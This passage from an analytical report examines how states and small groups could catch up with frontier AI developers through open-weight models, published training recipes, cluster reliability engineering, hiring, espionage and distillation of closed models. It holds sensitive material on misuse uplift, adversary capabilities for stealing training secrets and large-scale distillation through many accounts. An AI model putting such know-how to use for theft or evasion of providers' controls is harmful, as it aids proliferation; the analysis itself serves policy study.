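A lag only delays harms that need a fixed level of ability. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent letter this year will still be able to write one next year. For crimes that depend on volume, a model's price may matter more than its strength. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security researchers are increasingly worried about such cheaper models.

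Biological weapons belong partly in this category, because the human immune system does not improve with each new model. Zhang describes a test from August 2025 in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models in the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A lag of a few months would help only if governments used it to prepare, such as by improving screening of DNA orders. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would still have to grow and handle living organisms, and a model can supply only part of that skill.

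The lag is an obstacle for a group whose plans require it to be ahead. A criminal with a six-month-old model can rob a badly defended company, but cannot expect to outdo the leading laboratories at AI research or the richest firms at algorithmic trading. For those aims, a model that anyone can download is no substitute for being able to train a better one.

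## How much training knowledge remains unwritten

A group that wants to train its own model can start with published work. The more of the know-how it finds there, the more its success depends on chips and money, as defenders of the compute view expect. One way to judge how much of the know-how is public is to compare what developers have published with what their staff say the work required. The missing knowledge may be secret, tacit, or unknown to anyone.

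### Reports from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. It recorded crashes and restarts as the people on call dealt with them. That same year, the BigScience collaboration released BLOOM, another open counterpart of GPT-3. Hugging Face had launched the project because it worried that a few companies would keep training knowledge to themselves. Dozens of contributors spent a year building the training software, the data and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). OpenAI had already published a paper on GPT-3, but without the code or the data.

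By 2024 the reports on leading open-weight models contained more exact settings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) specifies how the learning rate rose over 8,000 steps and fell over the next 1.2 million, and when Meta doubled the batch size (the number of tokens the model processes before each update). Meta also added non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages during the run, and cut material it had come to think was poor, but the passage on these changes gives no amounts.

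Other developers drew on the design of DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024. Moonshot AI started from its architecture when designing Kimi K2, which is unrelated to the K2 models from Abu Dhabi.

Later reports are not reliably more open. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documents for 41 releases against 24 requirements for disclosing how a developer did the main training. Compared with the previous release in the same family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The table gives some of the scores.

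| Model | Year | Requirements met, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 14 |
| Llama 1 | 2023 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 5 |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 3 |

None of the 27 open-weight releases provided the training code or enough information to recreate the data, while all 14 fully open ones did. A report with a low score can still be useful to a competitor. Fifteen of the 24 requirements concern data, so a developer that explains its methods well but keeps its data secret will score badly. DeepSeek-V3 met only five requirements, but other teams still learned a great deal from it.

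*Kimi K2* (2025) is similarly useful. It describes a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and it presents MuonClip, the optimizer that the company designed to prevent such spikes. Even so, when Hugging Face's training specialists compared the settings of leading models, they had to guess a basic one for Kimi K2. They listed the spread of its initial random parameters as "Likely 0.006", the value that DeepSeek uses.

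The fully open projects disclose much more, though most of their models are smaller. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its data and code, but Islam and Zaman found that its documents omit the computing power of the final run, which OLMo 2's documents had included. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the successor to the Swiss model that Ticino uses for translation, lists every training dataset with its version and licence. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that its developers trained entirely on chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival. A team that cannot get NVIDIA chips can therefore study a complete example of training on other hardware.

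### What a reader could reproduce

The records for SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon are among the most complete, and they are good at different things.

The SmolLM3 playbook is best at explaining the reasons for the team's choices. It gives the complete settings for Hugging Face's standard trial, which trains a one-billion-parameter model in a day and a half on eight chips. It also names the datasets and explains how the team chose their proportions. For English web text, the team tried five ratios of two public collections on the full-sized model, found that 50/50 and 60/40 worked best, and picked 50/50. The playbook also reports failures. For example, the company had tried two automatic methods for choosing a data mixture in earlier projects, and neither beat careful trials by hand. The playbook includes the code that fixed the random-seed bug.

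The main SmolLM3 run took 276,480 chip-hours, and trials and debugging took another 161,280, or 37% of the total. A team that copied the playbook's final recipe exactly could avoid most of that 37%. A team that wanted a different model would need its own trials, and the playbook is less help with those. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trials but chose to write an organised account rather than list them all, so readers cannot see everything that failed. It sensibly advises teams to test only changes that would help their purpose or improve the training itself, but that leaves hundreds of candidates, and choosing among them still takes judgement.

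*K2-Horizon* provides the best materials, which are close to an experienced colleague's notes for every day of the project. The release contains 21.6 terabytes of data from the main training stage, logs of 58 runs, and 17 collections of code, including the software for reinforcement learning. An outsider could load one of the flagship model's 68 checkpoints, continue training on the same data, and check whether the loss followed the recorded curve.

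The later stages would be harder to reproduce exactly. For these, the K2 team released the programs that generate the data instead of the data itself. Language models write much of this data, so a second attempt would yield different text. The reinforcement-learning environments, in which the model works with a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, would also be hard to reproduce exactly. The training software and the programs that create tasks are available, but a live search engine would not return the same pages a year later. A careful team could probably make a model about as good, but not an identical one.

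All 58 logged runs belong to the six finished models, and the report covers the small trials behind them more briefly. In one of these trials, the team tested the batch size for its flagship. It had planned a batch of 67 million tokens, close to the 63 million that DeepSeek-V3 had used, and it tried scaled-down versions of this batch, and of one half the size, on three small models. The smaller batch reduced the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text the models had not seen, it helped two of them by only 1.1% and 0.4% and made the third 0.1% worse. The team decided to halve the flagship's batch. A reader can check every number behind that decision, but even this detailed account doesn't explain when such mixed evidence is good enough to act on.

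Experts may not know some of what the reports leave out. The K2 models with 3.7 billion and 7 billion parameters had the same data and recipe, yet the smaller one needed one rollback and the larger one needed 43. Kimi K2 had no loss spikes. Llama 3 had few, and Meta never had to intervene to stop training from diverging, although it used the same ordinary optimizer as the K2 team. The K2 team also examined the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly each batch pushes the parameters. It gave warning only in the last ten steps before a spike, so an experienced engineer watching it could not have foreseen the spike much earlier than a beginner.

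### OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, in February 2025. Its official document on the model (OpenAI, 2025) mentions "new supervision techniques" and some familiar post-training methods. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes that the company did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

Two months later, three people who built the model talked about the work in a recorded discussion with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, automatically generated notes on the discussion, the team began planning about a year before the run, and the project eventually took hundreds of people. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team had to spread the run over several and change software that had worked for GPT-4. The team started the run with many problems unsolved. Progress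 was so slow at first that the status tracker showed a finish date about two years away, and the timeline became feasible only as engineers fixed problems during the run.

OpenAI's engineers had several unexplained symptoms during training, including a crash that happened perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, which was rare enough to ignore. They voted on the likely cause, and the real one got the fewest votes. It was a fault in a function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a public software library that many developers use for training. OpenAI's code happened to reach a part of it that hardly anyone else used. A single correction removed symptoms that had seemed unrelated.

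This story is weaker evidence for expert intuition than it first appears, because the experts guessed wrong. Their experience showed when they refused to tolerate a rare crash and were willing to read through obscure code. This kind of knowledge is also easy to pass on, because once a developer fixes a bug in a public library, no later team has to find it.

The staff also said that when something in the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Suppose it costs s to stop and investigate, and L to ignore a real fault. If the chance that the fault is real is p, the team should investigate when

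pL > s.

If p is one half, it should stop whenever a real fault would waste more than twice as much as stopping would. This rule is easy to learn, but estimating p from a noisy curve is hard, and the staff compared it to "reading tea leaves".

Published logs could also help a beginner with that. The K2 team counted 376 spikes in the flagship's main training. The accepted run contained 154 of them, and the rest were on branches the team discarded. An outsider can study which spikes passed and which the team had to undo, although repeated failures at the same place probably inflate the second count. OpenAI's engineers have the same kind of record for larger models, but they keep it private.

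The discussion also contained evidence that the work gets much easier with time. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of the GPT-4.5 training, estimated that OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch with five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He based this on GPT-4o, a model of about the same quality, which OpenAI had trained with methods from the GPT-4.5 project and a much smaller team. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that knowing a thing is possible is "a huge cheat code". MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded the same about later bomb programmes.

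Paino's five to ten people would already have OpenAI's code and years of experience with it, so we can infer little from the estimate about what ten outsiders could do. It is good evidence that know-how that once required hundreds of people can be turned into software within a few years. Software is explicit knowledge, so much of what separates outsiders from the frontier may be secret rather than tacit.

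Some training skills have not yet been written down. Lambert writes in Interconnects that managing "yolo runs", large runs that combine many choices nobody has tested separately, is a coveted skill that stays with the people close to the models. He also observes that frontier laboratories judge a model by hundreds of tests at once, compared with about ten for Tülu 3, and that nobody has settled how best to do this, so newcomers have no established method to read about.

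### Problems that appear only at scale

Other problems are hard to learn about from documents because few people have encountered them. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the engineer Shawn Wang argued that training extremely large models depends on "hard-won expertise" in running clusters, some of it specific to one company's equipment.

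Llama 3 gives an idea of how such problems grow. During 54 days of training, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run used 16,384 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). If each chip independently causes interruptions at the same rate r, the average time between interruptions on n chips is

T = 1/(r × n), with r = 419/(54 × 16,384) ≈ 0.00047 per chip per day.

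That is one interruption for every 2,100 days of chip time. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in those 54 days, or about once every 295,000 days of chip time. The table applies both rates to clusters of different sizes.

| Chips | Example | Time between unexpected interruptions | Time between significant manual interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | A small cluster | 8 days | 3 years |
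| 384 | SmolLM3 | 5.5 days | 2 years |
| 16,384 | Llama 3 | 3 hours | 18 days |
| 51,000 | 10^26 operations in 90 days | 1 hour | 6 days |
| 100,000 | A very large cluster | 30 minutes | 3 days |

The last column depends on only three cases, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude. The other column is also rougher than it looks, because chips differ a good deal in reliability. The H100s in the Llama 3 run went about twice as long between failures as the previous generation. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips, compared with the formula's prediction of about 49 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 256 chips would fail about every 32 hours. A small team may therefore get plenty of practice with ordinary crashes, but it will seldom see the unusual ones.

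The same is true of rare software bugs. A bug that appears once in a million chip-hours would have had about a 24% chance of appearing at least once in the main SmolLM3 run, while in the Llama 3 run it would have appeared about 21 times in those 54 days. Some problems occur only on large clusters. When Meta's chips all paused to save a checkpoint, the data centre's power demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts. One slow chip could also slow down thousands of others without producing an error message.

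A team can still learn some of these lessons on a few chips, because a problem may come from the length of a run rather than the size of the cluster. SmolLM3's training speed kept dropping after Hugging Face solved its storage problem. The engineers suspected the hardware until they reproduced the drops on a single server. The program that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps, and the drops shrank when the engineers reduced that number from 3.2 million to 32,000. They had missed the problem in short trials, but anyone who has read about it can now check for it in an afternoon.

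Automatic recovery is indispensable on a large cluster. If every interruption costs d hours in restarting and lost work, the share of time the cluster spends usefully is

T/(T + d).

If each failure wasted half an hour, a cluster of 256 chips would still do useful work more than 99% of the time, one of 16,384 chips about 86% of the time, and one of 100,000 chips only half the time. The largest cluster would then need twice as many chip-hours for the same result, which by the earlier delay calculation is equivalent to being five to eight months behind. To stay above 90%, it would have to recover from each failure in less than four minutes.

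Developers have published a good deal about how to keep training runs going through interruptions. Meta kept useful training time above 90% on the Llama 3 run, and automation handled all but three problems in the 54 days. Meta relied partly on a recorder, built into PyTorch, that shows which chips stopped communicating. *TrainMover* describes another system for handling interruptions, and the K2 team released the training software it used for its runs. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reached 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. ByteDance's system flags sudden fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradient norm, so it may detect a hidden fault only after the fault has damaged the training.

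These results suggest that reliability on clusters of about 10,000 chips now depends mostly on good engineering from published designs. At 100,000 chips, a newcomer would have less to copy, and its equipment might fail in ways the software does not cover. But its operators would also learn quickly, because at the Llama 3 rate a cluster of that size would have about 330 unexpected interruptions in its first week, nearly as many as Meta had in 54 days. A state that can afford the cluster can probably also afford the failures its operators would learn from. A small group is unlikely ever to need what they would learn.

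### A test of the written record

An outside team could settle much of this question by trying to reproduce a large model from its documents alone. The team should be good engineers who have never worked on a large training run, and they should have a cluster similar to the original. As in the Nth Country Experiment, they would not talk to anyone who knew the answer, and they would write down every question they couldn't answer from the documents.

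The best measure of outsiders' success would be the computing power they used, including failed runs and trials, compared with that of the original main run. Hugging Face needed about 1.6 times (437,760/276,480) the computing power of its main run to produce SmolLM3. If outsiders matched the model's scores with less than that, the playbook would have conveyed most of what Hugging Face learned. If they needed three or four times as much, the playbook would be missing something important.

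Two more teams would show what was missing. One would get the original code as well as the documents, and the other would get the code and a weekly call with the original engineers. If the team with the code did much better than the team with only the documents, that would mean the code contains knowledge that the reports omit, which others could get through publication or theft. If only the team with the weekly calls did well, the missing knowledge would be tacit. All three teams would have to record how much help they got from AI agents that can debug training runs.

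At $2 per chip-hour, repeating the main SmolLM3 run would cost about $550,000. Repeating the main training of the K2-Horizon flagship would cost about $5 million, assuming 250 trillion operations a second as before, and would be a more convincing test because the model is much larger. Neither run would show what it takes to run 100,000 chips or to improve on the frontier. But a government about to spend billions on a national model could cheaply find out whether its engineers are ready, and if they succeeded, it would have a team that had trained a large model once.

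## What hiring, returning researchers and espionage bring a state

Besides learning from published reports, a state can hire people who have trained frontier models, bring home researchers who went abroad, steal a developer's files, or train its own model on a foreign model's answers. Each method gives the state a different kind of knowledge.

| Channel | What it carries | What the state must still supply |
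|---|---|---|
| Hiring people who have trained frontier models | Tacit knowledge, and the secrets they remember | Chips, data and enough other specialists to make a team |
| Returning or home-trained researchers | Research skill, and tacit knowledge if they have worked on large runs | Practice at the frontier, if they have had none |
| Stolen files | Secret knowledge, such as code and data recipes | People who can use them, and chips |
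| Distillation | The behaviour of a finished model | A model to train, a cluster and most of the training method |

A thief who takes a finished model's weights can use the model at once, but does not learn how to make the next one.

### Hiring people who have done the work

xAI shows how quickly hired experts can build a frontier model. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023 with about a dozen people, most of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It released its first model that November, built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, and released Grok 4 in July 2025, 28 months after its founding. In April 2026, Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) listed Grok 4 as an example of frontier AI alongside models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and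 sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

Meta's attempt to buy expertise has been less clearly successful. Its Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. That summer Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of the pay packages were reportedly worth more than $100 million.

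Toner's examples of frontier systems do not include a Meta model. The summary of *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, also leaves Meta out. It lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the models that Chinese companies have copied from. These omissions are only weak evidence that Meta still trailed, because Toner was giving examples and because anyone can download a Llama model and use it without a covert account.

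The two cases suggest that a buyer with a very large cluster can go from nothing to near the frontier in a little over two years, and that famous recruits do not guarantee it. We can't tell from them how much the people contributed, as opposed to the chips or the management.

A state would probably hire more slowly than xAI, which could recruit from rivals in the same country, whereas most states would have to persuade people to emigrate. Money is a smaller obstacle. Paying 50 engineers $10 million each for a year would cost $500 million, about 2% of the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading cluster in 2028.

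A state also needs the right mix of people. Suppose that a training team needs ten specialties and that each veteran has one of them. A company that can choose its recruits needs ten people. A state that has to accept whoever agrees to come, with each specialty equally likely, would need on average

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 people

before it had all ten. Real engineers often know more than one part of the work, which lowers both numbers, but the difference helps explain why a sanctioned state gains less from each defector than a company gains from each recruit.

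### Researchers who return and researchers who never left

China has relied less on hiring veterans than these examples might suggest. The best evidence comes from two studies of DeepSeek by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston for the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The first, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace where the researchers named on the company's first five papers had studied or worked. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two later papers.

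| | April 2025 study | June 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever affiliated with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors with known careers seem to have learned their trade without leaving China. Experience abroad was probably more common among the 31 core team members, who contributed to all seven papers, than among the authors as a whole. Only ten of the 31 had purely Chinese careers, although some of the other 21 may have incomplete records.

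That experience was usually brief and probably involved little frontier training. In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with American ties had spent one year in the United States. The 49 had been at 65 institutions, including universities and medical centres, and no institution had hosted more than three of them. They could have learned a lot about research there, but few would have had the chance to learn how to run a training cluster of thousands of chips, so DeepSeek's staff presumably learned that at DeepSeek.

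The first study lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and at Otsuka, a drug company, which are unlikely employers for people who train language models. The catalogue may have confused some of them with other researchers of the same name, which would probably exaggerate the authors' foreign experience. Also, not every author trained models. Of the 197 people credited on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 148 worked in research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance.

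Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States fails to keep the researchers it trains. In the update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But researchers who stayed in America are unlikely to write papers for DeepSeek, so the American-trained researchers in a sample of its authors will mostly be people who went back. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in America, 900 stayed, and 20 of the 100 who returned joined DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek would find that nearly all its American-trained researchers had returned to China. Epoch AI thinks the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career staff about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

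China has had even less success in attracting foreigners. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants. Yet for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The ratio appears to leave out Chinese citizens who returned home, who matter most in the DeepSeek data. A country with fewer emigrants to call back would do worse than China at recruiting researchers from abroad.

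Governments are also making it harder for researchers to move. The United States has made it more difficult for companies to hire them from abroad, and visa rules, export controls and security reviews now affect what used to be career decisions. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that famous researchers and founders will still find ways to travel, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs will move less. Li says that this stops the movement of "the tacit layer", the knowledge people gain through practice.

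This is plausible, since published papers will still circulate internationally and mid-career engineers are often the people who know why a run failed. But Li's claim is a forecast, and the restrictions could affect China in two ways. Fewer Chinese engineers would gain experience in American laboratories, and more of those who would have emigrated would gain it at home. The second effect could be larger in a country where several companies already train large models, but engineers who stayed in a country with no such companies would have nowhere to practise.

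### What spies can take

A developer's algorithmic insights are harder to guard than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the RAND report that defines the term, explains that a company can lock up the files containing its weights, while its insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An insight may be a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code or a trick that fits in a few sentences. Some of the most valuable insights are short, so a company cannot rely on their size to make them hard to steal.

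RAND sorts adversaries into five levels by what they could put into one operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with some security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hacker |
| 3 | Ten professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate or well-funded terrorist group |
| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Many state intelligence agencies |
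| 5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Level 3 also includes a company's own disloyal employees, who have less money but far better access.

The report is based on published literature and the judgement of 20 experts in AI and security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. They judged whether an adversary at each level could feasibly use each of 44 ways to obtain an insight. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into scores on a five-point scale, compared the scores with the experts' opinions of possible defences, and used the gaps to design five matching levels of security.

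The experts rated approaches that work through people or exploit weak procedures as highly feasible at every level. Even an amateur might learn something from an indiscreet employee. The experts were estimating what was possible, not counting incidents, so their ratings don't show how common such leaks are. The ratings do suggest that small groups can get some of the same secrets as states.

A small group would have trouble using a stolen training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the recipe is valuable only to someone with enough chips, data and engineering talent, though a thief who lacks these could sell it to someone who has them. A small group could therefore help a state catch up without being able to train a frontier model itself.

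The delay formula from the compute view can also put a value on a secret. At the eight-month halving rate, a method that cuts the computing power a team needs by a fifth (k = 1.25) saves at most

8 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 2.6 months.

Ten such methods would save almost 26 months if their effects multiplied. A single stolen idea usually saves little time, but a whole code base, or an engineer who remembers dozens of tricks, could save years. The gain disappears once others publish or rediscover the methods, so stolen files may lose much of their value if the thief takes a year to understand them.

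Protection has drawbacks too. RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means that each employee sees only what the job requires. At the two highest security levels, a company may have to use isolated facilities, vet staff as strictly as a government does and restrict their travel and conversations. Engineers who can't discuss each other's failures will learn less from them, so a developer that defended itself fully against states might lose some of the lead it was trying to protect.

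### Proved thefts and official warnings

The clearest court case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google. Toner reports that in January 2026 Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The court found Ding guilty of taking large volumes of confidential information from Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI. The verdict does not establish that any Chinese developer trained a better model as a result.

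Toner describes two other breaches. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology, the kind of secret RAND is concerned with. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner attributes neither breach to a government. Both show that outsiders can get at training secrets, but not who benefited.

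Officials and experts claim more than these cases show. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). They may be right, because victims often discover good espionage late or never, and governments keep much of what they know secret. For the same reasons, outsiders cannot tell from public cases how many months espionage has saved China.

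China may also have had less reason to steal training methods than Americans tend to assume. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, whereas China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most uses. A country with that aim can tolerate being half a year behind. Lohn thinks the incentives are changing, because the best models now give an advantage in cyber operations and because Anthropic did not release its strongest model, Mythos, to the public.

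Lohn distinguishes stolen designs from the knowledge needed to make them work. A country that stole the plans for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest features on chips, would still struggle to build one. Keeping such a machine running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. Soviet bomb designers had a similar problem using the description of the bomb that Klaus Fuchs gave them.

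AI agents may be weakening this protection. Lohn observes that companies are writing down how they operate so that software agents can do more of the work. When an AI developer does this, some of its engineers' tacit knowledge ends up in files that a thief can copy. If an agent can also follow the instructions, the thief needs fewer experienced people. Nobody has published a measurement of how much training knowledge is now written down this way, but the trend makes espionage more valuable to a newcomer each year.

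### What distillation transfers

Distillation requires no spy inside the company. In the original technique, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" assigns to every possible next token v. Training minimises

L = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v),

summed over the possible tokens. A customer who pays for access to a closed model usually receives only the finished text and not the probabilities. The student then learns to predict the words that the teacher chose, which conveys less per token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's distillation as a kind of synthetic data.

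The student's developer learns what a good answer looks like, but not how the teacher was trained to produce one. The developer still needs a base model, a working cluster and a way to combine the new examples with the rest of its data. Toner likewise argues that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training but cannot reproduce a whole model.

Distillation can, however, replace some human judgement. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a developer can also use a stronger model to remove poor material from its training data or to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The K2 team used quality filters and human reading to remove poor material. A less experienced team could rely on the stronger model to judge which documents and answers are good, even if nobody on the team could explain its choices.

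The known campaigns were large. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert, quoted by CNAS, estimates that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even if one company had received all of them, that would be only 1% to 3% of the 15.5 trillion tokens in Kimi K2's main training. But it is a lot for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune R1. If the three companies had shared the Claude data equally, each would have had 8 to 21 times that amount.

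### The dispute over how much distillation explains

The US government's position on distillation hardened during 2026. In April a White House memorandum described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, to distil American models. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI) in their advisory. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, concluded that it had made their work much faster and cheaper, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

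The advisory does not estimate how much time or money any company saved, and one of its claims cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so GPT-5 data may have gone into the later versions, but it could not have gone into the originals that surprised American developers.

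China rejected the accusation against Moonshot and said that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Anthropic's Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

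Xian's reply is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, because nobody could do the main training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in two weeks. It is weaker against the narrower accusation that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of post-training, because a company can start collecting answers within hours of a release. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days. If Fable 5 was the model that Anthropic switched back on at the start of that period, after the June shutdown, some customers had already used it. The copyright argument is about whether distillation is theft and is irrelevant to how much it helped.

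CNAS argues that distillation must benefit the companies that use it, since capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would otherwise be making a remarkable mistake. Their use of it shows that they expected some benefit, but not necessarily a large one. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, which a company that spends hundreds of millions on chips would pay for quite a small improvement.

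CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation improved models on particular tests. CNAS notes that few companies in China sell expert-written data and practice environments, so Chinese developers may be getting these from American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* replies that such companies are easy to start and would appear in China once there was demand. It predicts that losing access to American models would set some laboratories back for a while, and would hurt independent ones more than Xiaomi or ByteDance, which have plenty of data from their own products.

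Others doubt that the effect is large even now. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that examples from frontier models give reasoning training a very good start, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely, and adds that public evidence does not establish its importance. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, notes that developers can increasingly use strong open-weight models as teachers. A company that lost access to Claude and GPT could use these models to replace part of what it had been getting.

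The doubters seem closer to the truth about the base models, because most of the know-how in the earlier sections, such as how to divide a model among chips and recover from failures, never appears in a chatbot's answers. The agencies' claim is more credible for post-training, where a few billion good examples can change a model's behaviour a lot.

### Whether China needed these channels

Chinese companies evidently used some of these channels but may not have needed them. DeepSeek did not need a large group of experienced researchers returning from abroad, and most of its staff whose careers are known had never held a position outside China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the strong results of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, achieved with about a tenth of the usual computing power, at least partly to better algorithms. Chinese developers could also learn much from one another, as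 Moonshot did from V3.

China's home-trained engineers still learned from American papers, open models and, later, distilled data, and China would have been slower without these sources. But published work is available to every country, and very few have produced a lab like DeepSeek. China also had a very large supply of trained people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliated institutes alone account for 53 of the 211 authors whose records Zegart and Johnston examined.

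China's experience suggests that a state can acquire the know-how mostly at home if it has many good universities and several companies that train models. Few other states meet those conditions. A small rich country could not train enough specialists quickly, so it would depend much more on hiring. Distillation would be a poor substitute, because it helps most when a competent team already has a base model to improve.

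### How to measure the time each channel saves

The benefit of a channel such as hiring or espionage is the time it saves a developer in reaching a given level. The savings from several channels do not simply add up. If hiring alone saved 12 months and stolen code alone saved six, the two together might save only 13, because the new engineers would already know most of what was in the code.

Distillation is the easiest channel to test. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but CNAS estimates that a full-scale version would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also require data that Chinese companies will not share. A smaller version could start from one of the checkpoints the K2 team released and use a teacher model whose licence allows it. If post-training without the teacher took k times as much computing power to reach the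 same scores, the delay formula would convert k into months. The experiment should include new tasks as well as familiar tests, since a student model may copy the teacher's answers without gaining its general ability.

If American developers block the accounts, the results may also show how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. If distillation is the core of their strategy, their models should fall steadily further behind the best closed ones, beyond the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tasks. If Interconnected is right, the gap should widen for a few months and then narrow again, and independent companies should suffer more than Alibaba. The comparison is fair only if chip supplies stay about the same.

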